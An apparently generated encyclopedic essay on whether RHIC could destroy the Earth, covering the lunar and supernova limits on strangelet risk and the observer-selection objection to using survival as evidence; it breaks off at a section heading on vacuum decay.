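# The Moon's survival as evidence of collider safety, and the problem of observer selection

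## The feared collider disasters and the objection from our own survival

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, that smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Shortly before it started up, members of the public asked whether its collisions could destroy the Earth, and a panel of four physicists answered that they could not. Part of their reasoning was that cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei and other particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In 2005 a physicist and a philosopher objected to a similar argument, which infers that planets are safe from the survival of one's own. They argued that this survival is poor evidence, since nobody would be around to record the opposite result. The dispute bears on collider safety and, more widely,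 on what survivors may infer about a danger from having survived it.

### The collider and the panel

According to Dunlop and Fischer's *The many lives of RHIC* (2026), nuclear physicists proposed RHIC within a year of the July 1983 cancellation of ISABELLE, a proton collider whose 3.8-kilometre tunnel had already been built. RHIC used that tunnel, and its construction began in 1991. Its main purpose was to make quark–gluon plasma, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called quarks, bound together by others called gluons. At a high enough temperature, protons and neutrons melt, and the quarks and gluons move almost freely, as they last did about a microsecond after the Big Bang. Gold nuclei first collided at RHIC in 2000, and the machine ran its last beams on 6 February 2026.

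*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) traces the alarm to a March 1999 article about the new machine in *Scientific American*. One reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to ask whether the collider was certain to fall short of the energy needed for a miniature black hole. In a published reply, Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, dismissed the black hole but mentioned that the collisions might produce strangelets, small lumps of a new form of matter. He added that a doomsday from strangelets was "not plausible" either. The exchange set off a wave of newspaper stories, as Wong recounts in *The Safety of Strangelets*. On 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London ran one titled "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

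By then Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a committee of Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner later complained that its members were hardly disinterested. According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the committee finished by the end of September. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), Jaffe, the chair, gave its conclusion that there were "no credible mechanisms for catastrophic scenarios at RHIC".

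The first version of the panel's report also claimed that cosmic-ray collisions alone gave "ample reassurance", and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected. As Kent (2003) describes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the panel had derived several upper bounds on the chance of destroying the Earth and said that one of them, roughly 1 in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew such remarks and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The revised report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 2000.

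### The three scenarios

The first fear was that a collision would create a black hole that would swallow the matter around it. This fear is easy to dismiss because the collision would have to squeeze all its energy into a space far smaller than a nucleus. Kapusta notes that a black hole with the energy of two colliding gold nuclei would have a radius of about 10⁻³⁴ femtometres, while a gold nucleus has a radius of 7 femtometres.

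Vacuum decay is harder to dismiss by calculation. Physicists think that empty space can exist in more than one state, much as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state does not have the lowest possible energy, a violent enough disturbance might shift a small region into a lower-energy state. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory suggests that triggering this change would take far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but Jaffe and colleagues conceded that theory alone gives no unequivocal bound, so they turned to cosmic rays for reassurance.

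They gave most of their attention to the strangelet. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the other two. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter with many strange quarks in it might nevertheless have less energy than ordinary nuclei, which would make it the more stable form. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into it by themselves, because many quarks would have to change at the same moment, and changing only one or a few raises the energy. A ready-made lump would be another matter. For such a lump to threaten anyone at a collider, according to the review, four conditions must all hold:

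1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, with no outside pressure holding it together. Searches have found no sign of any.
2. Very small strangelets must at least be long-lived, because two gold nuclei supply only about 400 protons and neutrons between them. Surface effects should make small lumps unstable.
3. A collision between heavy nuclei must be able to produce such a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and dense, whereas the collision is extremely hot, and the panel repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.
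4. The most stable composition must carry negative electric charge. Equal numbers of the three quarks would give no charge at all, but the strange quark's extra mass should make it the scarcest of the three, which leaves the lump positive.

The panel knew of no plausible reason why either of the last two should be true, and each makes the other less likely. A strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1 would need 22 of its 60 quarks to be strange, and every additional strange quark makes production less likely.

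The chance of making a strangelet at RHIC can be roughly estimated. Measurements at a lower-energy Brookhaven accelerator suggest that each added proton or neutron multiplies a clump's yield by about 0.02, and the panel assumed a further factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. An ordinary collision makes about one clump of two protons or neutrons. Adding 18 more, along with 22 strange quarks, lowers the yield to about one such 20-particle strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC's planners expected 2×10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one is about 2×10⁻³⁵. The panel thought this a generous overestimate, because it assumes that the clump would turn into strange matter once it had formed. The figure is still an extrapolation, and the panel admitted that the event is hard to model because it is so unlikely.

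### The runaway reaction

A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because its charge would repel other nuclei. It would gather electrons and form an unusual atom. The panel therefore called a strangelet dangerous only if it was negatively charged and lived long enough to come to rest and begin converting ordinary matter. At RHIC, it would have to live for more than about a ten-millionth of a second to cross the detector and stop in the shielding. It would also have to start at less than about a tenth of the speed of light, or collisions on the way would probably break it up.

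Once the negatively charged strangelet had stopped, an ordinary nucleus, which is positive, would quickly capture it. The strangelet would drop into the lowest orbit around the nucleus, react with it and absorb several of its protons and neutrons, releasing energy. The strangelet would now be larger and positively charged, so it would stop absorbing them for the moment. But if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would capture electrons, each of which turns an up quark into a down or strange quark, until its charge was negative again. Another nucleus would then capture it, and the cycle would repeat.

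Any single quark might take a long time to capture an electron. But a larger lump has more quarks that can do so, so the growth would be exponential, at least until the heat began to vaporise the surrounding material and drive it away. Jaffe and colleagues described three ways the process might stall: the strangelet might reach a size at which a positive charge is stable, there might be no stable strangelet of the next few sizes up, or the energy released might blow the lump apart. They did not know enough about the strong nuclear force to count on any of these, and they knew of no absolute barrier to the growth. The case for safety therefore had to be that no dangerous strangelet would ever form.

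### What cosmic rays add

For strangelets, the panel built that case mainly on theory. The report's conclusion shows the change between its two versions. In the version that Physics Today reported in *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000), the panel concluded that the feared mechanisms were excluded "by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". In the revision, it concluded that established physical laws exclude them, and cited the observations "in addition". The panel stressed that it did not consider the cosmic-ray analyses "central to the argument for safety".

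Arguments from natural collisions still matter because the panel called its own ability to predict complicated phenomena from the theory of quarks imperfect, and a reader who doubts the theoretical estimates will want a check that depends on them less. Marburger argued that collisions of comparable energy have occurred in nature for billions of years, with no evidence of any disaster.

If each collision of a given kind has the same small chance p of starting a disaster, and N such collisions have occurred in nature, they should have caused about Np disasters. If there have been none, p is unlikely to be much greater than 1/N, and a collider that adds n collisions runs a total risk of no more than roughly n/N. For vacuum decay, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees made this count in 1983. About 10⁴⁷ collisions of heavy nuclei at RHIC's energies have taken place close enough, and long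 enough ago, for their effects to have reached the Earth by now. Dividing RHIC's 2×10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a bound of 2×10⁻³⁶. The count is for iron nuclei. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, so the bound for gold is weaker, at 2×10⁻²⁶.

A committee at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory used the Moon in this kind of argument in 1979, well before RHIC. Its one-page paper, which Kapusta reprints, considered whether the laboratory's own accelerator, the Bevalac, might create a super-dense form of matter that would grow by consuming its surroundings. The committee reasoned that if this could happen in a laboratory, it should also happen where cosmic rays strike the Moon, and in billions of years it had not.

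Every form of the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the natural collisions are like the artificial ones. This is a question for physicists, who disagreed about it in the Moon's case. The second is that if natural collisions had caused disasters, someone would have noticed.

### The objection from survival

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom attacked the second assumption in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), warning that many earlier bounds on such disasters give "a false sense of security". Their first premise is that observers can find themselves only in places where no fatal disaster has yet happened. Observers will therefore see a surviving planet whether disasters are rare or common, so the Earth's survival does not show that disasters are rare.

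A visitor to a town makes the same mistake if he sees that all its three-hundred-year-old houses are sound and concludes that builders in those days were skilled. The bad houses fell down long ago. He would find only sound ones whether one in ten had fallen or nine in ten, so he can learn very little from their soundness about how many fell. This mistake is called survivorship bias. In the Earth's case, we have in effect lived in one of the houses all along and would have died if it had collapsed. Bostrom calls this second kind of bias an observation selection effect, and in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* he derives it from the fact that "all observations require the existence of an appropriately positioned observer".

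Tegmark and Bostrom give an extreme example. Suppose that vacuum decay typically sterilises a region of space every 10,000 years. At a constant rate, the chance that a given planet survives for the 4 billion years that life has existed on Earth is e⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Yet any observers who do exist must be on a planet that has survived. On this view, hypotheses should be compared by their likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Observers find their own planet intact with probability 1 whether vacuum decay is frequent or rare, so this evidence cannot favour either hypothesis.

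This objection applies directly to one passage of the RHIC review. On vacuum decay, where theory gave no firm bound, Jaffe and colleagues followed Hut and Rees in writing that "our existence is evidence" that no such transition has occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. That is true, but Tegmark and Bostrom reject using our existence to infer how often such transitions occur. By the same reasoning, RHIC's quarter-century without a catastrophe would be equally weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

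Neither author thought that colliders were dangerous. They used a different argument, based on the date of the Earth's formation, to conclude that disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. The objection itself is also disputed. Its critics argue that we should not take the existence of observers for granted when weighing the evidence, because a dangerous world is less likely to contain observers.

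Even if the objection is right about the Earth, the panel's evidence against the dangerous strangelet was the survival of the Moon, where nobody lives. Does the objection apply there too?

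## How the Moon's survival limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet

This section considers how much the Moon's survival would prove if it were unbiased evidence. Physicists had already looked for strangelets in accelerators and found none, but the most sensitive searches, at Brookhaven's older Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), ruled out only rates above about one strangelet in 10⁹ collisions. RHIC was to make 2×10¹¹ collisions, so a rate just below that limit would still allow about 200 strangelets there. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that the searches therefore could not show that RHIC was safe. The panel needed evidence from a place where far more heavy nuclei had collided.

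Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei such as iron, but those that reach a star, a gas giant or a planet with an atmosphere, like the Earth, nearly always strike a light nucleus first. Such a collision is unlikely to make strange matter. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its rocky surface contains plenty of iron. The panel also chose it because its environment is well known and it is plainly not made of strange matter.

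### Counting the collisions

Physicists give the energy of a cosmic-ray nucleus in GeV per nucleon (proton or neutron). One GeV is roughly the energy contained in a proton's mass. About 5×10¹² iron nuclei with more than 10 GeV per nucleon hit the Moon every second. Over five billion years, or about 1.5×10¹⁷ seconds, that comes to about 8×10²⁹ impacts. This total assumes that the rate has held steady, and meteorites show that it has for billions of years, according to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), a separate analysis by physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

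Only some of those nuclei hit iron. At six Apollo landing sites, iron oxide makes up between 4.2% and 17.2% of the soil by weight. The panel assumed 4%, which means about 12 atoms in every thousand are iron. Multiplying the number of nuclei by 0.012 gives about 10²⁸ iron-iron collisions, or 6×10¹⁰ every second. At that rate the Moon undergoes as many collisions in four seconds as RHIC's planners expected in ten years.

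Most of these collisions, however, are much less energetic than RHIC's. Ten GeV per nucleon is about the energy of the AGS, which fired its beam at a stationary target. When a moving nucleus hits one at rest, much of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward, whereas in a collider the two nuclei meet head-on and all of the energy is available to produce new particles. To match RHIC's beams of 100 GeV per nucleon, a cosmic ray needs about 20,000 GeV (20 TeV) per nucleon. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy E falls in proportion to E^(−1.7), so raising the threshold 2,000-fold cuts the count by a factor of about 400,000, to 2×10²².

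RHIC collided gold rather than iron. The panel grouped together all cosmic-ray nuclei with more than 70 protons as "gold" and assumed they were 10⁻⁵ times as abundant as iron, the low end of estimates that ran up to 10⁻⁴. This gives about 10²³ collisions of "gold" with lunar iron at the lower energy and 2×10¹⁷ at the higher. The higher-energy figure is an extrapolation, because nobody had directly measured nuclei that heavy above 10 GeV per nucleon. Gold is too scarce in lunar soil for gold-gold collisions to give a useful limit.

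### Strangelets that break up before they stop

A strangelet made on the Moon might not last long enough to do harm. At RHIC, nuclei with equal and opposite momentum collide, so a strangelet could emerge nearly at rest. On the Moon, a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so most of the debris keeps moving in the ray's direction, probably too fast for a strangelet to stop intact. The strangelets most likely to survive are those that come off the struck lunar nucleus at low speed.

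To estimate how many survive, the panel supposed that a strangelet slows down by knocking electrons out of atoms, and that any collision with a nucleus on the way destroys it. For a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1, the chance of stopping intact is then

P = exp[−350(γ − 1)], where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

v is the strangelet's starting speed and c is the speed of light. The chance is about 17% at a tenth of the speed of light, 0.07% at a fifth, and 5 in 100 million at three-tenths.

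Nobody has ever seen a strangelet made, so estimates of how many would start out that slowly are largely guesswork. The panel assumed that production rises in proportion to v^a at speeds v near zero, and tried values of a from 1 to 4. A higher a means fewer slow strangelets. In the least favourable case, a = 4, only about 5×10⁻⁸ of the strangelets made on the Moon would stop intact, compared with about 2×10⁻² of those made at RHIC. A strangelet made on the Moon would therefore be roughly 3×10⁻⁶ times as likely to survive as one made at RHIC. The panel rounded this down to 10⁻⁶, in effect counting a million lunar collisions as one collision at RHIC.

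### From the count to a limit

Let p be the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet that stops intact. If iron-iron collisions at the lower energy are just as productive, about 10²⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × p, or 10²²p, disasters should have happened on the Moon. None has, so p is unlikely to be much more than 10⁻²². Multiplying this by the 2×10¹¹ collisions in RHIC's planned lifetime bounds the chance that it ever makes a dangerous strangelet at 2×10⁻¹¹, or one in 50 billion. This bound, the lunar limit, depends on which lunar collisions are a fair substitute for RHIC's.

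| Lunar collisions | Number in 5 billion years | Limit per RHIC collision | Limit over RHIC's lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron on iron, above 10 GeV per nucleon | 10²⁸ | 10⁻²² | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, above 20 TeV per nucleon | 2×10²² | 5×10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, above 10 GeV per nucleon | 10²³ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, above 20 TeV per nucleon | 2×10¹⁷ | 5×10⁻¹² | 1 (no limit) |

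The collisions most like RHIC's, in the bottom row, give no limit. The panel said it took the top row "very seriously" because it considered iron heavy enough and thought strangelets more likely at lower energies. More violent collisions scatter their nucleons at higher speeds, so fewer move together closely enough to clump. As this predicts, the yields of clumps at three accelerators fell as the energy increased.

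All four limits are weaker than they look, because each is the value of p at which the Moon should have suffered one disaster on average. At that value, the chance of no disaster is still e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore not clear evidence against a risk that large, as Kent pointed out in a 2015 note. Rejecting a value of p with 95% confidence requires an expected three disasters, because e⁻³ is about 5%. The limits then become three times weaker, at 6×10⁻¹¹, 3×10⁻⁵ and 6×10⁻⁶ for the first three rows.

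Kent suspects that the panel was at first comfortable with a limit of 1 in 10,000 because exponentials like these look so reassuring. On the figures in the first version of the panel's report, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000). If RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have met only one, and its chance of surviving would be 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

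### The limit from supernovae

Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that, like those at RHIC, can leave their debris nearly at rest. Such collisions happen in interstellar space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet almost head-on with almost equal energy. The galaxy's magnetic field would hold a slow strangelet close to where it formed, and the thin hydrogen gas would bring it to rest in about five million years. If the surrounding gas later collapsed into a star, the strangelet would end up inside and start converting the star. The conversion would release about 10⁵³ ergs, a hundred times the energy that a supernova puts into light and motion, and would presumably look much like a supernova.

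Over ten billion years, these collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶p strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers would have noticed if converted stars increased the number of explosions by half, so p must be below about 10⁻¹⁹. This limits the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet over RHIC's planned lifetime to 2×10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. If stars converted slowly, they would not explode, but they would make galaxies brighter than observed. On the most pessimistic assumptions about timing, the limit is a hundred times weaker.

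The figure of 2×10⁻⁸ counts only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold, at RHIC's energy or above. The panel thought this too strict. Admitting energies as low as those of the AGS multiplies the number of collisions by 40,000, and admitting iron multiplies it by 10¹⁰, because iron can replace gold on both sides. The panel gave the resulting limit as 10⁻²¹. (Its two factors would in fact give a limit about 20 times lower still.)

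### Ways around the limits

Dar and colleagues had used stars instead of the Moon because they saw a gap in the lunar argument. If strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of mass of the two colliding nuclei, all those made at RHIC would emerge slowly enough to survive. Those made on the Moon in equally energetic collisions would move with γ at around 100, and under the survival formula they would have effectively no chance of surviving. The Moon's survival would then provide no limit, however many collisions the Moon had undergone.

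The panel replied that it knew of no physical reason to expect this. A strangelet needs a high density of nucleons to form, and after a collision the density is highest among the fast-moving fragments of the original nuclei. Theory also suggests that particle production is much the same across the middle range of speeds, so a spike at one speed would conflict with the principle of relativity. The panel called the required pattern "bizarre". Dar and colleagues did not expect it either, but assumed it because it was the worst case.

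Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that the lunar limit can fail even without an odd pattern of speeds. As a self-described devil's advocate, he suggested that iron might be a poor substitute for gold. If only collisions between two nuclei as heavy as gold make strangelets at any significant rate, none of the lunar limits holds. He also doubted the survival formula and asked why *a* had to lie between 1 and 4. Raising *a* from 3 to 4 weakens the limit about seventyfold, and raising it to 5 would presumably weaken it by a similar factor again.

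On iron, the panel answered that the laws of physics should not change abruptly between conditions that differ only slightly. This is plausible, since two iron nuclei together have 112 nucleons, more than enough for a strangelet of 20. But it is a judgement about physics that the Moon's survival cannot confirm.

RHIC's own collisions later provided some evidence about the panel's assumptions. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) noted that RHIC had by then collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. A model that treats the collision as a hot furnace correctly predicted the mix of particles from both gold and copper. Every kind of particle observed had a spread of speeds similar to or broader than the panel had assumed. The density of nucleons in the debris also fell as the energy rose, which supports the panel's view that strangelets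 would form more easily at lower energies. These are measurements of ordinary particles, so they support the panel's assumptions about strangelets only by analogy. A direct search with RHIC's STAR detector found no strangelets, but it could exclude only rates above about one per million head-on collisions.

The supernova limit has a different weakness, which Kent and Walter Wagner raised in correspondence with the panel. A strangelet might survive for the ten-millionth of a second it needs to stop at RHIC, yet decay in space long before a star swept it up, since stars take millions of years to form. This problem does not affect the lunar limit, because a strangelet has as much time to react in lunar soil as in RHIC's shielding. The panel replied that a ten-millionth of a second was already near the top of its estimates for strangelets that decay by shedding nucleons, and that heavier ones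 might last that long but would be much harder to make. The panel still accepted that the possibility compromised the supernova argument.

Kent listed three more ways in which the supernova limit might fail:

- Strangelets might break up in space at speeds below a tenth of the speed of light. The limit weakens with the inverse cube of the critical speed, so halving that speed makes it eight times weaker.
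- Absorbing hydrogen might turn a strangelet into something harmless, even if absorbing heavier nuclei would not.
- The recoil from repeated decays might speed a slow strangelet up again until a collision destroyed it.

Dar and colleagues granted that someone can always invent a hypothesis that defeats this kind of argument. Their example was strange matter that is stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, so that a star could contain a small strange core without exploding. They estimated that this would require tuning the underlying theory to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

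A dangerous strangelet could escape both limits only if it left no trace on the Moon, either because of its speed or because only gold can produce it, and also failed to destroy stars. The panel considered such combinations highly contrived but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

### How sure a limit can be

Kent's more general objection is that to be sure a risk is below some tiny number, one must be at least that sure of every assumption used to derive it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed the same idea for catastrophic risks in general, arguing that a probability estimate is suspect if it is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that iron is a poor substitute for gold. The overall risk is then at most 2×10⁻¹¹ plus a thousandth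 of whatever the risk would be in that case, and the lunar evidence puts no limit on that second term.

The panel's best reply is that a strangelet is no more likely just because a limit fails to rule it out. If iron turns out to be a poor substitute for gold, one piece of evidence for safety is lost, but there are still theoretical reasons to think strangelets nearly impossible to make at RHIC. This reply is correct but incomplete. It does mean that the one chance in 1,000 should not be read as a chance of disaster. However, Kent cautioned that the limits are not independent of the theory, because they depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and break up. A mistake in those assumptions could undermine both.

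Kent argued that most of the limits, even taken at face value, are too weak to be reassuring by themselves. With six billion people then alive, a risk of 10⁻⁵ amounts to 60,000 expected deaths, and a risk of 2×10⁻⁸ to 120. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd". Kent stressed that these figures are upper bounds, consistent with a true risk of zero, but he held that a bound offered as sufficient reassurance should be acceptable even if the true risk were that high. By comparison with British rules on radioactive waste, he suggested that an acceptable risk would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Even the strongest lunar limit, spread over ten years, is about 2,000 times higher than that. The panel's rescaled supernova limit easily meets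 the standard, but only if iron can stand in for gold and strangelets last long enough to reach a star.

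## When evidence from another body escapes the objection

The lunar limit counts as evidence only if people on Earth could have survived to see a Moon that had turned into strange matter. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that the most straightforward way to remove the bias is to rely on "objects whose destruction would not yet have affected life on Earth", and they named the planets from Mercury to Neptune. If one of these had collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years, its gravity would still pull on the other planets, and astronomers would detect that pull but find no ordinary planet there.

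The claim that the lunar evidence escapes the objection applies a criterion from one paper to evidence from another, and the Moon might not meet that criterion. The paper that gives the criterion does not mention the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues relied on the Moon but never discussed selection effects.

### How much independence the argument needs

Call a body independent if its destruction would have left observers on Earth alive to notice. Independence comes in degrees. Let L be the number of lunar disasters that a hypothesis leads us to expect over the Moon's lifetime, and let s be the chance that Earth would still have observers after one. The Moon escapes with probability e^(−L). Otherwise something destroys it, with probability 1 − e^(−L), and observers remain in a fraction s of those cases. Given that we exist, the chance of seeing an intact Moon is then

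P = e^(−L) / (e^(−L) + s(1 − e^(−L))).

The table shows what this means for the strongest lunar limit, the one based on iron collisions at the lower energy.

| Chance s that observers remain | Chance of an intact Moon if L = 10 | Value of L ruled out at 95% confidence | Limit over RHIC's lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 3.0 | 6×10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 7.6 | 1.5×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.000001 | 0.98 | 17 | 3×10⁻¹⁰ |
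| 0 | 1 | none | none |

If we always survive lunar disasters, the formula reduces to e^(−L), and the evidence has its full force. If they always kill us, we are certain to see an intact Moon however large L is, so the evidence is worthless. Between these extremes, the limit weakens surprisingly little. Even if only one disaster in a million left anyone alive, it would weaken by a factor of less than six, because e^(−L) shrinks quickly as L grows.

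However, s is a chance under given laws of physics, so it cannot include our uncertainty about what those laws are. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that the conversion of the Moon would always kill us, and 10% likely that it never would, cannot simply set s to 0.1. On Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, the Moon's survival is evidence against frequent disasters that leave us alive, but frequent disasters that kill us remain as probable as before.

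The formula also treats our existence as given. Anyone who counts our existence as evidence would instead use e^(−L) for any value of s. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the supposed bias does not arise at all.

### What a lunar disaster would do to the Earth

Dar and colleagues expected that if the Earth turned into strange matter, it would release several MeV per nucleon (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV) and leave a remnant about 100 metres in radius. They wrote that a runaway conversion would end in a "supernova-like catastrophe". The same process on the Moon would take place only 384,000 kilometres away. The figures that follow for the Moon are rough calculations, not published results.

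The Moon contains about 4×10⁴⁹ nucleons. If each released 1 MeV, which is less than Dar and colleagues expected, the total would be 7×10³⁶ joules. If this energy radiated evenly, the Earth would intercept about 5×10³² joules, roughly twice its gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull the planet apart. In that case s is zero, and the Moon's survival is no more informative than our own.

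The outcome would be milder if most of the energy escaped as neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost without interacting. But even if they took 99%, roughly the share in an ordinary supernova, the remaining 1% would still give the Earth over a thousand times the energy needed to boil away its oceans.

We could also survive if the Moon converted very slowly. If it released the energy evenly over 90 million years, the Earth would receive as much energy from the Moon as from the Sun, and that doubling would be fatal. Over five billion years, the Moon would add only about 2% to sunlight, but its surface would glow at around 2,000 kelvin, so it would be easy to tell from an ordinary Moon. The Moon's actual conversion rate is unknown. Dar and colleagues estimated that a star like the Sun would convert in about 130 years, but the matter around its strange core is much hotter and denser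 than the Moon's, and so falls onto the core faster.

The process might instead stop early if the heat drove nearby material away from the growing strangelet. Converting only about one part in 50 million of the Moon would release enough energy to blow the rest apart. The Earth would then receive less energy from the explosion than it gets from the Sun in two years, though falling debris could do far more damage. Even so, such a disaster might not have prevented us from existing. If L were 10, the first disaster would occur, on average, within the Moon's first 500 million years. Life could have begun or recovered afterwards, and we would now live on a planet without a Moon.

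Another danger, unrelated to heat, is that a collapsing body might throw out strangelets or black holes that go on to destroy the Earth, as Tegmark and Bostrom warned. Fragments of a shattered Moon would have only a short distance to travel to reach us.

Whether the Moon's survival is independent evidence depends on how strange matter would consume the Moon, which nobody has worked out in detail. If the conversion is slow or stops partway, the lunar limit holds almost unchanged. If it is complete, fast and bright, the objection applies to the Moon as much as to the Earth.

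### Asteroids, planets and stars

Tegmark and Bostrom's examples have the same problem. On the same rough assumptions, the sudden conversion of Neptune, which is 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth, would still send Earth enough energy to boil away its oceans. Converting any of the other planets would do at least as much harm. The planets' survival is independent of ours only if conversion is slow or nearly all the energy escapes as neutrinos.

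A small body is a better test. The number of cosmic rays that hit a body depends on its surface area, whereas the energy it could release depends on its mass, which falls faster than area as bodies get smaller. The asteroid Vesta has about 2% of the Moon's surface area, so it is hit by about 2% as many cosmic rays. If its surface contains at least as much iron as the panel assumed for the Moon, its survival gives a limit about 50 times weaker than the lunar one, or roughly 10⁻⁹ over RHIC's lifetime. But if Vesta were completely converted, the Earth would typically receive only about 2×10²⁴ joules, about 250 million times less than from the Moon and equal to about four months of sunlight. That much energy arriving all at once could cause a mass extinction, but it would warm the oceans by less than a degree on average. Life would probably continue, and if the disaster had happened billions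 of years ago, life would have had plenty of time to recover.

Dar and colleagues also pointed out that an asteroid made of strange matter could fall into the Sun and destroy it, so the Sun's survival gives a stronger limit than the Moon's. This argument brings the bias back, because we would not be here without the Sun. Kent suggested applying the same idea to other stars. If they too have airless asteroids that sometimes fall into them, strangelets formed on those asteroids should make the stars explode, and we could watch from a safe distance. He cautioned that in 2000 there was no firm evidence that other planetary systems resemble ours.

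Tegmark and Bostrom also cited planets outside the solar system that astronomers have seen pass in front of their stars, which shows that those planets have not collapsed. Nothing that happened to them could have harmed us. But they are weak evidence about strangelets. The ones known in 2005 were gas giants, where cosmic rays mostly strike light nuclei. Also, a planet that had shrunk to a tiny ball would never visibly dim its star, so a search for such dimming finds only planets that have survived. The evidence is sound only when astronomers first detect a planet by its pull on the star, which a collapsed planet would still exert, and then check whether it blocks the star's light.

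They also cited stars more than 10 billion years old, which would capture stray strangelets or black holes more readily than planets do. The supernova rate is even better evidence, because it includes the stars that died and also shows that others survived. A star exploding in another galaxy does not harm us, so the selection objection does not apply at all to the supernova limit of 2×10⁻⁸. The limit's weakness is that it assumes a strangelet lasts long enough to end up in a star, as Kent and Wagner had pointed out.

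### Black holes and dense stars

The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) also shifts from nearby bodies to distant ones. Some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances and might allow the LHC to create microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

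If such black holes are possible, cosmic rays already make them, and they travel at nearly the speed of light. One with an electric charge would lose energy as it passed through matter. The Earth could stop one with a mass below about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop one with a mass well above 100 TeV. The LHC's maximum is 14 TeV. Giddings and Mangano concluded that the long lives of the Earth and the Sun rule out any danger from charged black holes. This argument is open to Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, since we could not have outlived either body.

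A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would interact only through gravity and would probably fly straight through the Earth or the Moon. The LHC might make a slow one that stayed in the Earth, so the Earth's survival of cosmic rays would not show that the slow one was harmless, even without any selection effect. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remnants of stars, which could stop neutral black holes too.

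The danger depends on the distance below which gravity becomes stronger than usual. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's natural lifetime. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that are observed to be a billion or more years old. The two ranges overlap, which leaves no dangerous case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, which are the assumptions least favourable to finding an overlap.

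Old dense stars are evidence of collider safety even though astronomers can see only the ones that have survived. If black holes reliably destroyed dense stars within a billion years, observers on Earth would still be alive to notice that there were hardly any older ones.

### Why no body is independent for vacuum decay

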